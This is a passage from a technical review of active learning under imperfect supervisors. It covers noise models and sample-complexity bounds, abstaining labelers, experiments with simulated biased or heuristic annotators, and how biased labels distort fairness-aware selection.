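$$\mathbb{E}[s(x)\,r(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[s(x)\,(1-2r(x))\cdot\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq t(x)\}\big].$$

The first term is the rate of wrong labels among the selected examples. Dividing it by $\mathbb{E}[r(x)]$, the rate in the whole population, gives the exposure ratio. The ratio was about 1.2 for entropy sampling on all three crowd datasets from Totakura and colleagues. But the first term is the same for every classifier, so a high exposure ratio does not by itself make the learner choose a worse one.

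The second term determines which classifier is chosen, and in that term a mistake on $x$ now has weight $s(x)(1-2r(x))$. Since $s(x)$ is never negative, a selection rule can change the size of this weight in a blind spot, where $r(x) > 1/2$, but cannot make it positive.

Selection can produce a worse result than random choice. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a fifth of group 2, scattered along its length, and labels everything else correctly. Under random selection, the better threshold has an observed error of 3.5% and the worse one 4%, so the learner chooses the better one. Now suppose the selection rule picks the mislabelled examples three times as often as the rest, perhaps because it favours something unusual about them. In the same units, the better threshold's observed error rises to 5.5 while the worse one's stays at 4, so the learner picks the worse one and its true error doubles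 from 2.5% to 5%. Importance weights would prevent this.

Selection can also offset the effect of wrong labels. In the 40% row of the table, mistakes on group 2 count for 0.2 each. A rule that queried group 2 five times as often as everything else would bring this back to 1, and the learner would choose the better threshold. Importance weights would cancel this correction. The ideal correction is to multiply by $1/(1-2r(x))$, which Menon and colleagues use to recover the ranking by true error from noisy labels. This requires knowing where the supervisor errs and how often, though a rule that favours hard examples might make part of the correction by accident.

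### Coming close to the best observed error

A guarantee is agnostic if it assumes nothing about how the labels arise. Agnostic active learning guarantees that, with high probability, the learner's observed error will exceed $\nu$, the lowest observed error in the class, by at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee does not involve the target labels. When the supervisor calls all of group 2 negative, $\nu$ is zero, and the threshold inside group 3 satisfies the guarantee because its observed error is also zero. The blind spot makes the problem look easier, since $\nu$ would be 2.5% with correct labels.

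In the worst case, any active learner needs on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $d$ is again the VC dimension. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) attributes this lower bound to Kääriäinen and to Beygelzimer and co-workers. A simple case shows where the squares come from. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 20% of the data and are both right everywhere else. In the disputed region, the observed labels favour one of them by 52.5% to 47.5%. The better one then has an observed error of about 10%, one point lower than the other's. Detecting the 5-point gap takes roughly $1/0.05^2 = 400$ labels from the disputed region. An active learner can take all its labels there, but a random sample needs about 2,000 labels to include that many.

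The leading term in Hanneke's guarantee matches this lower bound. A supervisor with 20% random error makes $\nu$ at least 20%. When $\varepsilon$ is small, this limits the saving over random selection to about fivefold, ignoring constants.

Concentrating queries in a small region can raise the share of wrong labels the learner receives. Price and Zhou show that the chance of a query returning a label that contradicts the best classifier is at most $\nu$ times the largest value of $s(x)$. If 1% of labels contradict the best classifier, and the learner takes all its queries from a region holding 2% of the data, up to half of the answers may be wrong. Price and Zhou's algorithm therefore spreads its queries over many informative points instead of picking the single most informative one. It also weights the classifiers and lowers a classifier's weight by about 1% for each label it gets wrong,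 so one bad label cannot eliminate the best classifier, as it did in binary search.

Even so, the best classifier can lose ground for a while. Price and Zhou give an example with eight equally common kinds of point:

| Classifier | Starting weight | Predictions | Disagreements with observed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.9 | 1111 1111 | 4 of 8 |
| $h_2$ | about 0.1 | 1111 0000 | 8 of 8 |
| $h_3$ | one in a million | 0000 1110 | 1 of 8 |
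| Observed labels | | 0000 1111 | |

Almost all the weight is on $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the learner queries the second half, where those two disagree. $h_1$ makes no errors there and $h_3$ makes one, so $h_3$'s weight falls further below $h_1$'s. The learner doesn't query the first half, where $h_3$ makes fewer errors than $h_1$, until $h_2$ has lost most of its weight. If the budget runs out before then, the learner returns a classifier with 50% observed error when one with 12.5% was available.

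Price and Zhou prove that their algorithm needs at most about $\log |H|$ times as many queries as the best possible algorithm, where $|H|$ is the number of classifiers. But the guarantee only applies when $\varepsilon$ is at least some constant times $\nu$, so it cannot bring the learner arbitrarily close to the best classifier. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) has a guarantee with a similar limit for linear classifiers on normally distributed data. Its method needs about $\min(1/p, 1/\varepsilon)$ queries to find examples of the smaller class, whose share is $p$, and then a number roughly proportional to the dimension. The method can query any point, including points unlike anything in the population. Such queries can find the smaller class quickly when labels are perfect, but they may be worthless under agnostic noise, because an adversary can mislabel all points far from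 the data while hardly changing the overall error rate.

These results assume unlimited unlabelled data or free choice of query points. *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression* (2026) derives a lower bound that holds for every selection rule, given a finite pool and a particular learning algorithm. Part of that bound depends on how much the algorithm overfits and how poorly its built-in assumptions fit the task, and better selection cannot remove either.

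### When no example is worse than a coin flip

Stronger guarantees are possible under Massart noise, also known as bounded noise. Each example $x$ can have its own error rate $r(x)$, but every rate is at most some $r_{\max}$ below one half, and the class contains the target classifier. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes that the target classifier then has the lowest observed error in the class, equal to the average of $r(x)$. A learner that gets close to this error therefore also gets close to the target. Both conditions matter. In the 40% row of the table, every error rate is below one half, but no threshold matches the target labels, and the learner picks the wrong threshold.

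Under Massart noise, active learning can keep most of the advantage it has with perfect labels. Binary search over a thousand points takes about ten steps. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, independently on each query, the majority of 13 answers is right more than 99% of the time, so about 130 labels get every step right in at least nine runs out of ten. At a 40% error rate, each step takes about 130 answers, for a total of about 1,300. At either error rate, doubling the number of points adds only one step, whereas random selection needs about twice as many labels to locate the boundary equally well. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lists several algorithms that achieve such exponential savings, though only for some classes and data distributions.

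The calculation assumes that repeated answers are independent. A clerk who misreads a complaint will probably misread it again, so in practice the learner would have to query similar examples instead and assume that the errors on them are unrelated.

When the error rate is close to one half, repeated querying needs a very large number of answers to produce a reliable majority, over 13,000 at an error rate of 49%. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, give an algorithm that avoids wasting labels on such points. This is reasonable if the goal is low observed error, because choosing the wrong label for an example with $r(x)=0.49$ raises its observed error only from 49% to 51%. But the true error on that example rises from zero to 100%. An algorithm can therefore be close to optimal on observed error while giving up on the examples that the supervisor finds hardest.

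Hanneke and Yang also study Tsybakov noise, which allows error rates arbitrarily close to one half but limits how much of the data can have them. They prove that, apart from extreme settings of the noise, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than random selection for every class of finite VC dimension. Classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels when the noise is high, but when it is low, the number depends on the star number. This is roughly the largest number of points that could each be the only exception to the same pattern of labels. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals, because a very short interval could be anywhere.

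### A supervisor who can decline to answer

Hard examples cause fewer problems if the supervisor can say "I don't know". Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study a supervisor who errs or abstains more often near the boundary between the classes. In the simplest case, the learner seeks a threshold between 0 and 1.

One such supervisor always answers but errs with probability $\tfrac12(1-\Delta)$ at distance $\Delta$ from the threshold, while another never errs but abstains with probability $1-\Delta$. At a distance of 0.01, both give one informed answer per 100 queries on average. For the other 99, the first in effect flips a coin and the second abstains, so the learner cannot tell the first supervisor's informed answer from its coin flips. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, finding the threshold to within $\varepsilon$ takes $1/\varepsilon^2$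 queries with the first supervisor and $1/\varepsilon$ with the second, or 10,000 and 100 queries when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The algorithm of Yan and colleagues also learns from abstentions. It keeps an interval that should contain the threshold and repeatedly queries the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along it. It drops the left quarter of the interval if the labels at the first point are mostly negative, or if the supervisor abstains significantly less often there than at the midpoint, since more abstentions suggest that the threshold is nearer. It treats the right quarter the same way, then starts again with the shorter interval.

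If the second supervisor's answers are as unreliable as the first one's, a learner that uses only the labels needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ queries, or a million for a precision of 0.01. Using the abstentions as well brings this back down to about 100, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the error or abstention rates in advance. This works only if abstentions become clearly more common towards the threshold. A supervisor who abstained on 68% of queries everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 would give the learner no idea where in that range to look.

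The learner in this analysis can query any point repeatedly and get a fresh answer each time. In experiments with a fixed pool, the benefit was less dependable. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) tested methods designed for an abstaining supervisor on four datasets. When the supervisor abstained on the examples nearest the boundary, these methods beat the baselines only if it abstained on 20–40% of the data. Otherwise they had little advantage over random selection.

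Yan and colleagues argue that a noisy label might mislead the learner but an abstention never does. This follows from their assumptions that abstentions become more common towards the true boundary and that no answer is wrong more than half the time. A supervisor with a blind spot can violate both assumptions. If it confidently labels group 2 negative and abstains only in the middle of group 3, its labels and abstentions both lead the learner to the threshold with 5% error.

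## Experiments with annotators who err at random, on hard cases or in one direction

In theory, a selection rule can still work when it collects extra wrong labels, as long as no kind of example gets more wrong labels than right ones. Most experiments test this with simulated annotators, whose errors the researchers control.

### Why many wrong labels can do little harm

Suppose a region near the class boundary holds 5% of the data, and a supervisor mislabels 40% of the examples there but none elsewhere. Then 2% of all labels are wrong. If uncertainty sampling takes all its queries from that region, 40% of the labels it collects are wrong, and the exposure ratio is 40/2 = 20.

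Uncertainty sampling also collects twenty times as many right labels from the region as random selection does. Its 200 queries there return about 120 right labels and 80 wrong ones, while random selection makes only about 10 of its 200 queries there and gets about 6 right labels and 4 wrong ones. Suppose for simplicity that the whole region has one target label and that the learner predicts the majority label, breaking ties at random. Uncertainty sampling then gets the region right about 99.8% of the time, and random selection about 73% of the time.

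If the supervisor mislabels 60% of the region instead, 3% of all labels are wrong and the exposure ratio is still 20, but uncertainty sampling gets the region wrong 99.8% of the time, against 73% for random selection. At the same exposure ratio, then, uncertainty sampling helps a lot when the supervisor's error rate in the region is below one half and amplifies the errors when it is above.

Real exposure ratios are probably much lower than 20. The ratio was about 1.2 with the crowd workers of Totakura and colleagues. The size of the pool also limits the ratio. A rule that has queried a quarter of the pool cannot have a ratio above 4, because at 4 its queries already include every wrong label. Still, there is some reason to expect wrong labels to cluster. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) reports that hard-to-label pictures tend to lie close together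 when a pretrained network represents them as vectors, and its selection method allows for such clusters.

### Hard cases that stay below one half

Annotators' errors on hard cases could harm margin sampling either because it collects more wrong labels or because wrong labels near the decision boundary do more damage than the same number elsewhere. Uy's experiment distinguishes these two effects.

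The three datasets describe 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 telescope signals. The learner, a logistic regression, started with 20 correct labels and acquired five more at a time until it had 120. To decide which examples were hard, Uy trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on correct labels and gave each example a difficulty of

$$d_i = 1 - |2p_i - 1|,$$

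where $p_i$ is the probability of the positive class according to a forest that had not seen example $i$. The difficulty is 1 when the forest is undecided and 0 when it is certain. The chance of a wrong label was then

$$q_i = \rho + \gamma\,(d_i - \bar d),$$

where $\rho$ is the average error rate, $\bar d$ is the average difficulty, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the errors concentrate on hard examples. Uy set $\gamma$ to 90% of the largest value that keeps every $q_i$ between zero and 45%. If $\bar d$ is 0.2, for example, an average error rate of 10% means about 2% on the easiest examples and just over 41% on the hardest. At an average of 30%, the range is only from 27% to 43%, which is not very different from random error.

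On the breast tumours, errors on hard cases reduced margin sampling's lead more than random errors did. At every error rate from 2.5% to 20%, the difference was between 0.84 and 1.26 points of balanced accuracy, averaged over all budgets, which is large compared with the 1.77-point lead with correct labels. At 25% and 30% the difference was no longer clear, perhaps because the two kinds of error had become so similar. There was no clear difference at any error rate on the banknotes or the telescope signals. Uy suggests that the shape of the data might explain this, or how closely the forest's boundary matched the learner's, but the experiment's design makes it impossible to distinguish between these explanations.

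Averaged over the budgets, the lead over random selection was never negative, though it was at some individual budgets. With 30% errors on hard cases, margin sampling was ahead on the breast tumours at 13 of the 20 checkpoints but finished 0.24 points behind. The confidence interval runs from 1.33 points behind to 0.91 ahead, so the final deficit could easily be due to chance. With correct labels, the lead also faded, from a peak of about 2.5 points at 35 labels to 0.27 points when Uy extended that run to 400.

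To test whether the location of the errors mattered, Uy measured what share of margin sampling's labels were wrong by the end of the hard-case runs. He then reran margin sampling with random errors at that higher rate, so the two learners ended up with about the same number of wrong labels in different places. If errors near the boundary were especially harmful, the learner with errors on hard cases should have done worse, but in 24 comparisons it was never worse by a statistically reliable amount. On the telescope signals it did reliably better, by 1.38 points at a 10% error rate and 1.89 points at 15%.

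Uy leaves the reason for that reversal open. Timing may explain it, since the match holds only for the final total. Early on, the learner's boundary is in the wrong place, so it selects many examples that are easy for the supervisor. A supervisor who errs mainly on hard cases labels these correctly, but one with a raised rate of random error mislabels some of them, which makes it harder for the learner to find roughly the right boundary.

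*Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (Schein and Ungar, 2007) tested eight selection methods on data in which some categories were inherently hard to tell apart. None did significantly better than random selection, and entropy and margin sampling did worse, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Coder Errors on Active Learning* (Rehbein and Ruppenhofer, 2011). Entropy and margin sampling probably did worse because they keep selecting examples near a boundary where the categories overlap. More labels there do little to reduce the uncertainty and leave fewer for the rest of the data.

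### When uncertain examples always get the wrong label

Uy's cap of 45% rules out blind spots. Ahadi and colleagues ran a harsher simulation, in which an annotator's label is certain to be wrong once an example is uncertain enough. Each annotator has a reliability $a$ between 0.5 and 0.95, and each example has an entropy $e$ according to the current classifier. Under the milder of two error rules, the label is wrong whenever

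$$e\,(1-a) \ge 0.2.$$

With two classes, the entropy never exceeds 0.69. An annotator with a reliability of 0.5 therefore mislabels every example for which the classifier's top probability is below about 86%, while one with a reliability above 0.71 never makes a mistake. Slightly under half of the annotators should fall below 0.71, so even the most uncertain examples get about as many right labels as wrong ones. Under the harsher rule, roughly five annotators in six mislabel the most uncertain examples.

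The table compares the F1 scores of random selection and entropy sampling when each example goes to a randomly chosen annotator. F1 combines the share of positives that the learner finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

| Dataset | Milder rule, random selection | Milder rule, entropy sampling | Harsher rule, random selection | Harsher rule, entropy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
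| Heart disease | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.230 | 0.205 |
| Radar signals | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
| Sonar echoes | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Spam | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.230 | 0.143 |
| Forest cover | 0.396 | 0.388 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Random selection did better in seven of the ten comparisons. (Ahadi and colleagues write that it won on every dataset under the milder rule, but in their own figures entropy sampling is ahead on the radar signals.) Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, but the one on spam is solid, because scores there varied by only about 0.012 between the 100 runs. Both methods had the same annotators and number of labels, so this is amplification. Under the harsher rule, the annotators' errors lowered scores far more than the selection method did. On the radar signals, both learners fell from above 0.9 to about 0.1.

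Real annotators are unlikely to cause losses like these. In the simulation, the annotator's errors depend on the learner's uncertainty at that moment, so an email that anyone would recognize as spam gets the wrong label if the learner is unsure about it. The wrong label then helps keep the learner unsure about similar emails, which leads to more wrong labels. Uy avoided this feedback by taking each example's difficulty from a separate model. The simulation is also unusual in that each run labelled about 70% of the training data, which left little for a selection rule to choose between by the end.

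Ahadi and colleagues also ran a test that relied more on real people. It used 700 music clips from ten genres, which 44 crowd workers had partly labelled. Most combinations of worker and clip were missing, so the researchers simulated those labels with an error model fitted to the workers' actual answers. In that model, uncertainty makes an error more likely but not certain. The best of the eight methods was entropy sampling with the most uncertain clips going to the most accurate workers, which scored 0.690, ahead of random selection with workers assigned in the same way. The method Ahadi and colleagues designed to avoid the noisiest examples scored 0.682, although it had won nine of the ten comparisons in the simulations.

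### Errors in one direction

A person who follows a rule of thumb makes the same mistake on every similar case, and a language model may do the same. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, notes that these models now serve as annotators and can carry over biases from their training data. Fewer experiments have studied this kind of error.

In an early experiment, Rehbein and Ruppenhofer used 2,500 sentences containing the German verb *drohen* ("threaten"), which has three senses that people can easily tell apart. In a pilot, two annotators agreed on 99 of 100 sentences. The researchers could therefore treat the original labels as correct and add errors to the 2,002 sentences in the pool. In one condition, they replaced a share of the labels at random while keeping the proportions of the three senses. In another, they imitated a biased annotator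 by changing labels of a less common sense to the most common one. The table gives the accuracy after 500 additional labels.

| Nominal error rate | Random selection | Margin sampling, random errors | Margin sampling, biased errors | Margin sampling, biased errors and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.763 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| 12% | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| 16% | 0.726 | 0.758 | 0.706 | 0.739 |
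| 20% | 0.708 | 0.755 | 0.684 | 0.700 |
| 30% | 0.678 | 0.708 | 0.624 | 0.651 |

With random errors, margin sampling stays ahead of random selection throughout. With biased errors it falls behind at 16%, and at 30% it is more than five points behind. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer conclude that biased annotators can make active learning worse than random selection.

However, the paper never states which kind of errors the random-selection baseline had. The baseline's accuracy falls by 8.5 points as the error rate rises from zero to 30%. Over the same range, margin sampling loses 8.7 points with random errors and 17.1 with biased ones, which suggests that the baseline's errors were random too. If so, the table compares margin sampling under a biased annotator with random selection under an unbiased one. Random selection might have lost as much or more with the biased labels. The experiment therefore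 shows that biased errors hurt margin sampling more than random errors do, but it doesn't show that margin sampling amplifies their effect.

The number of wrong labels is also uncertain. In the published counts for the 30% condition, the most common sense gained 185 labels and one other sense lost 193, which is only about 10% of the pool. One of the runs with a nominal rate of 10% had almost as many wrong labels, 173. If only 10% of the labels in the 30% condition were wrong, each biased error does even more harm than the table suggests.

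That 10% run also gives a rare measurement of exposure to biased errors. Margin sampling queried 1,200 of the 2,002 sentences and received 93 wrong labels, a rate of 7.8%, against 8.6% in the pool. The exposure ratio was about 0.9, so the rule collected slightly fewer wrong labels than random selection would have. This is only one run, and the ratio could not have exceeded 1.7 because the rule queried 60% of the pool. But it suggests that a biased annotator can do harm even when the selection rule doesn't collect wrong labels more often than random selection would.

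The last column of the table shows the effect of a filter. After every ten new labels, Rehbein and Ruppenhofer trained five classifiers on artificial examples made by shuffling features among the sentences already labelled with the same sense. They threw out a new label if all five classifiers agreed on a different one, or if the classifiers were almost undecided. With biased errors, the filter restored margin sampling's lead over the baseline at an error rate of 16% but not at 20% or above. In the run with 93 wrong labels, it discarded 116 labels, of which 41 were wrong and 75 were right.

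Such a filter is better at catching occasional errors than consistent bias. The five classifiers learn from the annotator's earlier labels, so they can detect a label that departs from the annotator's usual pattern. If the annotator consistently mislabels a certain kind of sentence, the classifiers learn that mistake too, and the filter may start to discard the occasional correct label.

### Annotators who follow a rule of thumb

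Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2024), in *Active learning with human heuristics*, provide the missing baseline. Their simulated annotators follow one of two rules that psychologists use to describe quick human judgments. An annotator using the first rule, a fast-and-frugal tree, answers at most three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and can choose a class after any of them. In one of their examples, a tree distinguishes two varieties of raisin using two measurements of their shape. An annotator using the second rule, tallying, counts how many of a case's attributes point towards a class and chooses that class if the count is high enough.

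These annotators always give the same example the same label, so each example's error rate is either zero or one, and every example they get wrong is a small blind spot. Errors are most common among examples with attribute values near the median, because that is where the trees split each attribute.

The researchers used 15 two-class datasets, mostly from medicine, and ran each comparison 30 times. Random selection got its labels from the same simulated annotator as the other methods. The table shows their results converted to average accuracy over the whole run, with larger datasets counting for more. The figure in brackets is how many points entropy sampling added.

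| Learner | Correct labels | Labels from a fast-and-frugal tree | Labels from tallying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78.1% (+1.4) | 73.9% (+0.3) | 71.8% (+1.0) |
| Random forest | 84.3% (+2.3) | 74.7% (+0.1) | 73.4% (+0.1) |
| Support vector machine | 79.9% (+0.9) | 74.0% (+0.1) | 72.3% (+0.4) |

Most of the damage comes from the labels and occurs even with random selection, where switching from correct labels to a rule of thumb lowers scores by 4 to 11 points. Entropy sampling still helps a little on average, but it loses most of its advantage. The change is largest for the random forest, whose gain falls from 2.3 points to almost nothing. This may be partly because the scoring covered the whole dataset, including the training examples. A random forest more or less memorizes those examples, so correct labels raise its score and wrong ones lower it.

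The averages hide some real losses on individual datasets. With logistic regression, entropy sampling had lower accuracy than random selection on only one of the 15 datasets when the labels were correct, but on six with labels from the tree and four with labels from tallying. The largest gap was on a small set of echocardiogram records labelled by tallying, where average accuracy was 86.7% with random selection and 82.9% with entropy sampling. The next largest was on records of Indian liver patients labelled by the tree, where the figures were 67.6% and 65.4%. With correct labels, the two methods were practically level on both datasets, so the combination of selection and a biased annotator seems to have caused amplification in these two cases. Some of the other losses are tiny, and the published averages have no measure of spread, so the count of six is uncertain.

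Whether selection helped on the liver records also depends on the measure, so amplification can only be claimed for a specific measure. *Active learning with human heuristics* reports that accuracy fell while the average F1 score rose from 59.7% to 64.4%. Measures conflicted in a similar way on Uy's telescope signals, even with correct labels, since margin sampling found 3 to 9 points fewer of the true signals at a fixed share of false alarms.

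Ravichandran and colleagues also propose a selection method that prefers unusual cases, reasoning that a rule of thumb is less reliable near the median. When a rule of thumb supplies the labels, they report that the method's gain over random selection is 87% larger than that of entropy sampling, a difference of about 0.3 points in accuracy. They assume that people label according to such rules of thumb and did not test this with human annotators.

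Their follow-up, *A drop-out mechanism for active learning based on one-attribute heuristics* (2025), leaves the selection rule alone and changes what the annotator sees. Imagine a loan officer who looks only at the credit score and approves everyone above the median. An applicant whose score is barely above the median but whose income is far below it is likely to get the wrong label. If $a$ and $b$ are the distances of the two attributes from their medians, the researchers estimate the chance of a wrong label from the less telling attribute as

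$$P = 0.5 - \frac{1}{90}\arctan\frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)},$$

with the angle in degrees. When income is ten times as far from its median as the credit score, $P$ is about 0.44. The method considers hiding an attribute when $P$ exceeds 0.3, which happens when its distance is less than about a third of the other's, and it hides at most two attributes per case. The officer would then have to judge this applicant by income. The learner still trains on all the attributes.

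The estimate can never exceed one half, because the formula treats the true boundary between good and bad loans as unknown. In any actual set of applications that boundary is fixed, so an officer who always goes by the credit score will be wrong about the same applicants every time the learner asks about them.

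## Scoring progress with the supervisor's own labels

Consistent mistakes like the loan officer's do further harm when the supervisor's labels are also used to score the learner. Some selection rules compare the learner's performance across groups and request more labels for the worst-performing group. Developers use similar scores to decide when to stop labelling and which model to keep. If the supervisor labelled the examples used for scoring, any mistakes the learner copies from the supervisor count as correct answers.

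### Buying labels for the group that scores worst

Models often make more errors on one demographic group than on another, sometimes because the training data contain few examples of that group. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method that aims to make the loss on the worst-off group as low as possible, a goal called min-max fairness. At each step, the learner computes its loss on each group from a fixed set of labelled comparison examples. It then draws a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss and adjusts its parameters slightly to fit that example.

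For convex losses, such as the logistic loss of a linear classifier, they prove that after $T$ steps the average of the parameters, $\bar\theta$, satisfies in expectation

$$\max_i L_i(\bar\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_i L_i(\theta) + \frac{WG}{\sqrt{T}} + 2R.$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on group $i$, $W$ and $G$ are limits on the size of the parameter space and the gradients, and $R$ is the maximum error in a group's loss when measured on the comparison set. In a test of predicting readmission from 101,766 hospital records, the method had lower error than ordinary training for the two oldest age groups.

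The term $R$ accounts for sampling error in the comparison examples but not for wrong labels, so with a flawed supervisor the guarantee covers only observed loss. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that min-max fairness assumes accurate labels, and give the example of arrests, which measure crime poorly where policing is biased.

Even random error can mislead the rule, as in the earlier case where the learner looked worse on group A only because the supervisor had flipped a fifth of A's labels. Abernethy and colleagues foresee that a group that is hard to learn could likewise take up all the new labels. To prevent this, they draw some examples from the whole population, which would also give the other group some labels in the flipped-label case.

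Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2020), in *Fair Active Learning*, combine fairness with uncertainty sampling. Their rule picks the example with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,H(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(F_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}[F_{\text{after}}(x)]\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, $F$ is a measure of unfairness and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The label of $x$ is still unknown, so the learner retrains once with each possible label and averages the resulting unfairness. For example, suppose unfairness is now 0.20, and would fall to 0.16 if the label were positive and rise to 0.21 if it were negative. If the learner gives a positive label a probability of 0.3, the expected unfairness is 0.195, an improvement of 0.005.

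Anahideh and colleagues use demographic parity as their default measure, which requires the learner to accept the same share of each group. Checking this takes no labels, so wrong labels cannot distort the measurement. But demographic parity ignores accuracy, so a learner that accepted people at random would satisfy it. Equalized odds, which compares the groups' error rates, needs labels. For such measures, they propose labelling a small random subset before selection begins. This avoids sampling bias, but the labels still come from the supervisor.

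### How wrong labels reverse the comparison

Wrong labels can make a group's accuracy look either too low or too high, depending on whether the learner shares the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose there are two classes, a share $m$ of a group's labels are wrong, and the learner predicts the target label on a share $a$ of those mislabelled examples. On each of them, its prediction matches either the target label or the observed label, so

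$$\text{observed accuracy} - \text{target accuracy} = m(1-a) - ma = m(1-2a).$$

If the supervisor's errors are random, a good learner gets most of the mislabelled examples right, so $a$ is above one half and the group looks worse than it is. The group can look better than it is when the errors are systematic, because the learner may copy most of them.

Suppose 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have the target label "yes". The supervisor labels the men correctly but gives 20 of those 30 women a "no". The learner starts by predicting "no" for everyone and gradually learns to predict "yes" where the supervisor does.

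| The learner's "yes" predictions | Men, observed and target accuracy | Women, observed accuracy | Women, target accuracy | Women's observed lead | Women's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% | 70% | +20 | 0 |
| Half of the supervisor's | 85% | 95% | 75% | +10 | −10 |
| All of the supervisor's | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 | −20 |

The learner copies all 20 mistakes in every row, so the women's observed accuracy is always 20 points too high. As training goes on, the men's accuracy rises faster than the women's, so a gap opens on the target labels while one appears to close on the observed labels. In the middle row, the women's target accuracy is 10 points lower than the men's, yet adaptive sampling would collect labels for the men.

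The women's true accuracy still rises from 70% to 80%, so a growing gap does not mean the learner is getting worse for them. The table's figures do not depend on how the training examples were chosen, so random selection would produce the same pattern if the learner picked up the same labels.

### Two experiments with biased labels

Li and colleagues looked for these effects with five selection rules: random selection, uncertainty sampling, adaptive sampling, fair active learning, and a version of adaptive sampling that takes the most uncertain example from the chosen group. They trained every learner on observed labels, tested it on observed and target labels, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

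The first dataset, Adult, comes from the 1994 American census and records whether a person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. Income is a biased label for something like contribution to the economy, since it leaves out unpaid domestic work. Li and colleagues simulated a target label by switching randomly chosen women from negative to positive until both sexes had the same share of positives. Each run started with five women and five men and acquired labels one at a time, up to 200. The fairness-aware rules were designed to narrow the gap in true positive rates, the share of each group's positives that the learner finds.

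The second dataset had 1,471 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not by about ten of 170 crowd workers. Annotators often mark harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, partly because some words are insults only when outsiders use them. To create a worst case, Li and colleagues took each tweet's observed label from whichever of its workers had the largest gap in accuracy between dialects. The target labels were majority votes from an earlier project, which had told its workers to judge context rather than particular words. Selection started with ten tweets and added ten more in each of 60 rounds, with the aim of narrowing the gap in false positive rates.

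On the income data, fair active learning seemed to work when judged by the observed labels. Accuracy for women started above accuracy for men, and the gap shrank. On the target labels, accuracy was lower for women, and the gap grew. True positive rates followed a similar pattern. Women's observed lead disappeared at around 80 labels and then reversed, while on the target labels women started behind and fell further behind. On the tweets, uncertainty sampling brought the observed accuracy gap between dialects close to zero while the true gap grew, with lower accuracy for African American English.

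In both experiments, using the observed labels therefore misidentified the disadvantaged group. A rule that relied on them would have directed help to men and writers of other dialects, the groups the learner already served better.

### Why this is mostly inheritance and concealment

The title *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* refers to comparing a learner with few labels to the same learner with more. Showing amplification would require comparing a selection rule to random selection with the same number of labels. Li and colleagues report that the other four rules, including random selection, showed a pattern similar to the ones above, so the widening gap does not depend on adaptive selection. It is better explained by inheritance, because the learner picks up the supervisor's errors under every rule, and by concealment, because the observed labels make the gap appear to close.

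One result does suggest that the rules differ. On both datasets, uncertainty sampling had the smallest observed accuracy gap of the five rules but the largest true gap. Someone who used the observed labels to choose the fairest method would therefore have picked one that was less fair than random selection and the rules designed for fairness.

But much of that reversal may be due to arithmetic. If the learner copies nearly all of the supervisor's mistakes, and these affect 20% of the women, an observed lead of $g$ points for women corresponds to a true lead of $20-g$ points for men. Three methods with observed gaps of 12, 9 and 6 points would then have true gaps of 8, 11 and 14, which reverses their order. The method with the largest true gap could also be the most accurate for both groups, as in the last row of the table. Establishing amplification requires comparing true error rates, for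 each group or overall, and these can't be calculated from a gap between groups.

A further limitation of the income simulation is that some of the true gap would have appeared even with a perfect supervisor. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of positives in the Adult data at 31% for men and 11% for women. Equalizing these shares means switching about 22% of the women with negative labels to positive. The switched women are chosen at random, so nothing in the data distinguishes them from the women whose labels stayed negative. Even a learner trained on the target labels could be right about no more than roughly 80% of the women. This part of the gap might also have grown as the learner got better at classifying men. A run trained on the target labels would show how much of the gap comes from the supervisor's wrong labels.

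The tweets avoid this problem because people provided both sets of labels. However, the last round brought the total to about 610 labels, or nearly 60% of the training tweets. By then, no rule could have an exposure ratio above 1.7, so the rules had little room to differ.

### When neglecting a group does little harm

Misidentifying the disadvantaged group can steer the learner away from wrong labels. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, 10% of all labels are wrong, all of them women's. Suppose adaptive sampling takes half of its examples from the group that seems worst off, the men, and half from the whole population. Only a quarter of its examples are then women, so 5% of its labels are wrong and the exposure ratio is 0.5. With random error in one group, the rule would instead sample more from the mislabelled group.

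Whether the learner benefits depends on how much it needs labels from the neglected group. Ceccon and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the training data leave out a disadvantaged group. They did not use adaptive selection, but they tested their learners on data without the added bias. On the Adult data with the original labels, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.21 when the training data excluded women and 0.08 when they included them. After the researchers flipped 20% of the women's positive labels to negative, a moderate bias, including women no longer reduced the gap, which was again 0.21.

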